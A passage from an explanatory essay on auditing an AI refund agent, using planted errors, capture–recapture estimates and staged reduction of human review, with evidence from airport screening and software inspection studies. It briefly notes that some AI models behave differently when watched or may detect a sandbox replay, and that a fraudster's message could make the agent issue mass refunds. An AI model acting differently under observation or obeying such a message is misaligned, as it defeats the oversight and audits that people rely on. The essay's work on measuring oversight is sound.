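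The content of a correction can matter as well as its timing. If a reviewer rejects a figure of $480 without saying why, the system might replace it with another wrong figure, such as $4.80. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which studies AI systems that make clinical decisions, freezes a run at its first actionable error and continues it with no correction, a bare rejection, a structured correction, or the same correction in ordinary prose. The judge who scores the results doesn't know which version produced them. The study also checks what the system does next, because repairing one error doesn't guarantee that the next step is safe.

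### Planting errors

So far the audit has counted mainly errors that somebody noticed. To estimate how many others went unnoticed, the shop can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener raises the alarm, the system reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without it. In the United States, staff also carry inert bombs through checkpoints, according to TSA's *Covert Testing*. In software testing, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) credits a researcher named Mills with the idea of planting defects in a program before testers search it.

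The shop would copy 200 old refunds, put an error in each copy and mix the copies into the month's queue. Its software would block payment on the copies, so an error that reviewers missed would do no harm. If reviewers catch 170, their catch rate is 170 ÷ 200 = 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%.

Over the same month, the reviewers also catch 340 real errors in 20,000 refunds, not counting those that the agent would have corrected itself. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the total number is:

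340 ÷ 0.85 = 400

The agent therefore makes a hazardous error on about 2% of refunds, and reviewers miss about 60 of these errors a month. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, the agent makes between about 380 and 430 hazardous errors a month, and reviewers miss between about 40 and 90. The harm record could still be clean, because customers may not report a refund that is too large or notice one that is too small.

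False alarms would make this estimate too high, and planted errors that are too easy to catch would make it too low. The table shows how much the estimate could change.

| Assumption | Estimated real errors | Errors that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 85% of real errors, and all 340 corrections were right | 400 | 60 |
| Reviewers catch only 75% of real errors | 453 | 113 |
| 17% of the 340 corrections were false alarms | 333 | 50 |

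The false-alarm rate comes from *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI checker on published AI research. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker reported, or 83%. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so the researchers infer that it probably undercounts real ones.

### Are planted errors too easy?

Briand and colleagues cite an old objection by John Musa and others that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from airports. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security.

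Screeners who caught more planted images also found more of the smuggled items. But they found 79% of those items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. The same caution applies to the shop's 85%.

One reason might be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that without poor image alignment, the miss rate at one airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Difficulty seems to matter far more. In the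 covert tests, the odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the most complex cases as in the simplest.

The shop should therefore plant errors of varying difficulty and report a catch rate for each level. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on errors planted in scientific papers. Three of the strongest found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed more than 95% of even the blatant ones. An average over both kinds of error would depend heavily on the mix the researchers chose.

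Auditors can also easily forget to plant omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he began deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best AI system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A refund agent makes the same kind of error when it doesn't check whether a customer has already received a refund, and nothing on the reviewer's screen looks wrong.

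The auditor can use the random sample to check the estimated catch rate. If that rate is 85%, the auditor expects about three errors in 1,000 approved refunds. Finding fifteen would be strong evidence that the planted errors were too easy to catch or of the wrong kind.

Confirming a very high catch rate takes many more planted errors. Agent B from the earlier example depends on reviewers who catch 99.5% of its errors. If they caught 200 out of 200 planted errors, the rule of three would show only that they miss fewer than 1.5%, and at a 1.5% miss rate B would cause three times as many harms as its record suggests. To establish a 99.5% catch rate, they would have to catch about 600 planted errors without a miss.

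Planting errors also changes the catch rate being measured. People are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, and airports plant threats partly to counter this. The shop's 200 planted errors raise the share of refunds with an error from 2% to about 3%. If the shop stops planting them, its reviewers may become less alert, and their catch rate may fall below 85%.

### What two reviewers can reveal about a third group of errors

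Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many errors were missed without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many carry marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992.

In the shop, Ana and Ben review the same refunds without conferring. Ana finds 60 errors and Ben finds 50, of which 40 are on both lists. Ben has found 40 of Ana's 60, so he seems to catch about two thirds of all errors. If his 50 are two thirds of the total, there are 75:

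total errors = Ana's errors × Ben's errors ÷ errors that both found = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Together they found 70 different errors, so about five got past both of them.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that Ben is no more likely to find an error Ana found than one she missed. Real errors differ in difficulty, and colleagues tend to miss the same ones. In the next example, there are 100 errors, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

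| Kind of error | Number | Found by each reviewer | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 54 | 48.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 49 |

The formula gives 58 × 58 ÷ 49, or about 69 errors. The reviewers found 67 between them, so the auditor would conclude that only two are left when there are really 33. If Ana and Ben had both learned an outdated refund policy, they could miss every error it concealed, and the formula's estimate would leave those errors out.

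*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, explains that the estimate can also be too high when the reviewers search in different places. For example, Ana might check amounts while Ben checks whether customers are eligible. Chance also affects the estimate. In the report's example, a program has 100 errors, and two people find 20 and 25 of them. The estimate is 125 if both find four of the same errors, 100 if they share five and 83 if they share six.

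In practice, the estimate is usually too low. Briand and colleagues tested the method with professional inspectors at NASA, using software requirements documents whose defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and some undercounts were substantial. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes correcting them with a factor based on experience. The shop should have at least four people review the same sample and treat the result as a minimum.

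Replacing Ben with an AI reviewer might reduce the overlap in blind spots, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts, by people and by AI models, to pick out relevant research articles. Seven of the 316 relevant articles were each picked out in only one attempt, always by a person. According to the study, comparing attempts cannot reveal relevant articles that all of them missed.

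Planted errors can expose such a shared blind spot, as they did with Litvak's seven omissions, but only if somebody thinks to plant errors of that kind. Capture–recapture uses real errors but depends on different people noticing different things. If an auditor uses both methods and gets very different totals, at least one assumption is wrong.

### Reducing review in stages

The most direct way to learn how much reviewers contribute is to remove some of the review. The shop would start with refunds where mistakes are easy to correct, such as those under $50. A computer would randomly select a tenth of these to skip review, then a quarter, then half. Auditors would later check the reviewed and unreviewed refunds with equal care.

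If the agent makes errors on 2% of refunds and reviewers catch 85% of them, about 20 of every 1,000 unreviewed refunds would be wrong, compared with 3 of every 1,000 reviewed ones. An agent that made errors on 0.3% of refunds, with reviewers who caught nothing, would have the same harm record under full review, but its error rate would be the same with or without review. This trial can therefore distinguish the two agents, which even a very long clean record could not do. If no error exceeds $50, the trial would cost at most $1,000 for every 1,000 unreviewed refunds.

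The shop would move to the next stage only if errors stayed below a limit it had set beforehand. It would return to full review if they didn't, or if the agent's software changed. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue for a similar principle they call justified delegation. They would give an agent more freedom only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures, recover safely and keep control.

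The harm from reducing human review may well outweigh the savings. In a simulation in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), reducing human involvement from 3.02 to 1.90 interventions per case cut the share of cases completed safely from 55.6% to 45.2%. A company could reasonably accept such a loss on low-stakes, reversible tasks but not on others.

Companies that plan to replace human reviewers with an AI model should test the model on work in progress. Canale and Soulis asked four models to diagnose failed runs afterwards and to intervene in the same runs while they were under way. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the agent's success rate by 45 percentage points when it diagnosed the failure afterwards, but by only 31 when it intervened live. It often stepped in too early and told the agent to read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake.

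Auditors shouldn't randomly remove review when errors can't be undone. For a hospital's drug orders, for example, they have to rely on planted errors and replays instead. Even with small refunds, some customers would wait longer for their money because of a test they hadn't agreed to, so the shop should find and repay them without waiting for a complaint.

### Records that the company doesn't control

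The shop's log doesn't show what people outside the company do. A customer may return an overpayment in person, or give up on a refund that is too small. Austin's school bus violations were discovered because the school district had its own cameras. Banks, payment companies and consumer helplines could similarly reveal refund errors, but they would need a code marking the refunds an agent issued to count its errors separately.

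These outsiders can report only what they can see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which examines 695 incidents, finds that the way a company deploys an agent helps determine what users can know, see, stop and undo. A customer who receives no breakdown of a refund can't easily tell that it is $10 short.

Customers' reports would help check the estimate of 60 missed errors a month. If customers and banks reported 90 genuine errors in a month, the estimate would be too low. A count below 60 would prove little, because many people wouldn't notice an error or wouldn't bother to report it. Customers can't take Ben's place in the capture–recapture calculation, because they see only the errors that the reviewers let through.

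An independent body could also hold a copy of the shop's log, so that nobody at the shop could alter it after a problem arose. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for easy ways to report near misses and protected routes for raising concerns. But a shared store of logs would contain customers' messages and payment details. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reporting systems could leak data and become targets for attack.

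### Objections to borrowing from the road

Physics determines whether two cars are on a collision course, but no such law determines whether an agent's action will cause harm. This is less of a problem for refunds, because the bank will pay $480 at 6 p.m. unless somebody changes the entry, and the policy specifies what the customer is owed. It is a much bigger problem for an agent that writes business strategy, since experts may disagree for years about whether its advice was wrong. An auditor can ask several people to judge each case separately and then report how often they agree. If they seldom agree, the auditor shouldn't publish an error rate.

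Ordinary collaboration can also look like correction. A reviewer might add $10 as a goodwill gesture, or reword a message that was already clear. To filter out such changes, the auditor could show an independent assessor both versions without revealing which came from the agent. If the assessor can't tell which one breaks a rule or would cause a loss, the auditor would treat the edit as a preference and not count it. This test would still misclassify some edits, especially where the reviewer knew something about the customer that isn't in the log.

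People behave differently when they know that somebody is watching, and so do some AI models. The screeners in the airport study knew that planted images measured their performance. Planting errors all the time, instead of only during an audit, would at least mean that reviewers are measured under their normal working conditions. The agent never sees the planted errors, which go straight to the reviewers, but it might notice that a replay is running in a sandbox. An auditor can test for this by replaying ordinary successful refunds and checking that the agent handles them as it did the first time.

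Near-miss counts can become targets too. Briand and colleagues note that when a company sets a minimum number of defects for an inspection to find, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass. A company could also discourage corrections, as a self-driving car company might discourage takeovers. Reporting the catch rate alongside the error count makes this easier to spot, since reviewers who stop correcting real errors will probably catch fewer planted ones. A dishonest company could still plant easy errors, which is a good reason for the auditor to choose the planted errors instead.

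Monitoring can be a burden on the people who do the checking. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a minimum. Buser and colleagues found that a rough measure of one screener's performance required about 100 planted images, and that the reliability they recommend when scores have consequences for the screener required an average of 214. The shop's 200 planted errors are enough to judge the team, but they come to only 20 for each of its ten reviewers, which is far too few to justify disciplining anyone. The auditor could remove names from the data before the shop sees it, but reviewers might still resent the tests. Each planted error also takes time away from a real customer.

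Rare catastrophic errors are the most serious difficulty. A fraudster might discover a message that makes the agent refund thousands of orders at once. A year of mistyped amounts would give no warning of this, because the causes are different, as Heinrich's critics argued about explosions and cut fingers. Seeing no such event in 20,000 refunds is weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three it is compatible with up to three a month. The shop needs other protection, such as a limit on how much the agent can pay out in an hour and people who deliberately try to break the agent.

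### What an auditor could certify

At the end of the month, an auditor could certify that this version of the agent, with these permissions, reviewers and payment times, made a hazardous error on an estimated 2% of refunds. The auditor could also certify that reviewers caught 85% of 200 planted errors, and describe how hard those errors were to spot. If the shop had also reduced review on small refunds, the auditor could report how many more of those refunds went wrong. A buyer would then know that the clean record depended heavily on the reviewers.

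An auditor could also say whether the agent was better than human clerks, but only after auditing the clerks on similar requests, with errors planted in their work too.

The certificate would have to lapse whenever the shop changed the agent, the reviewers' workload or the time allowed for corrections. If the shop began paying refunds instantly, the agent would make the same errors, but its reviewers could no longer stop them before the money left.

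An auditor couldn't certify that the agent was safe from this evidence alone. The 2% covers only the kinds of error that somebody noticed or thought to plant, and it depends on reviewers catching real errors about as often as planted ones. The audit also couldn't show how many wrong refunds customers corrected without reporting them, or how the agent would respond to a fraud that nobody had tried yet.
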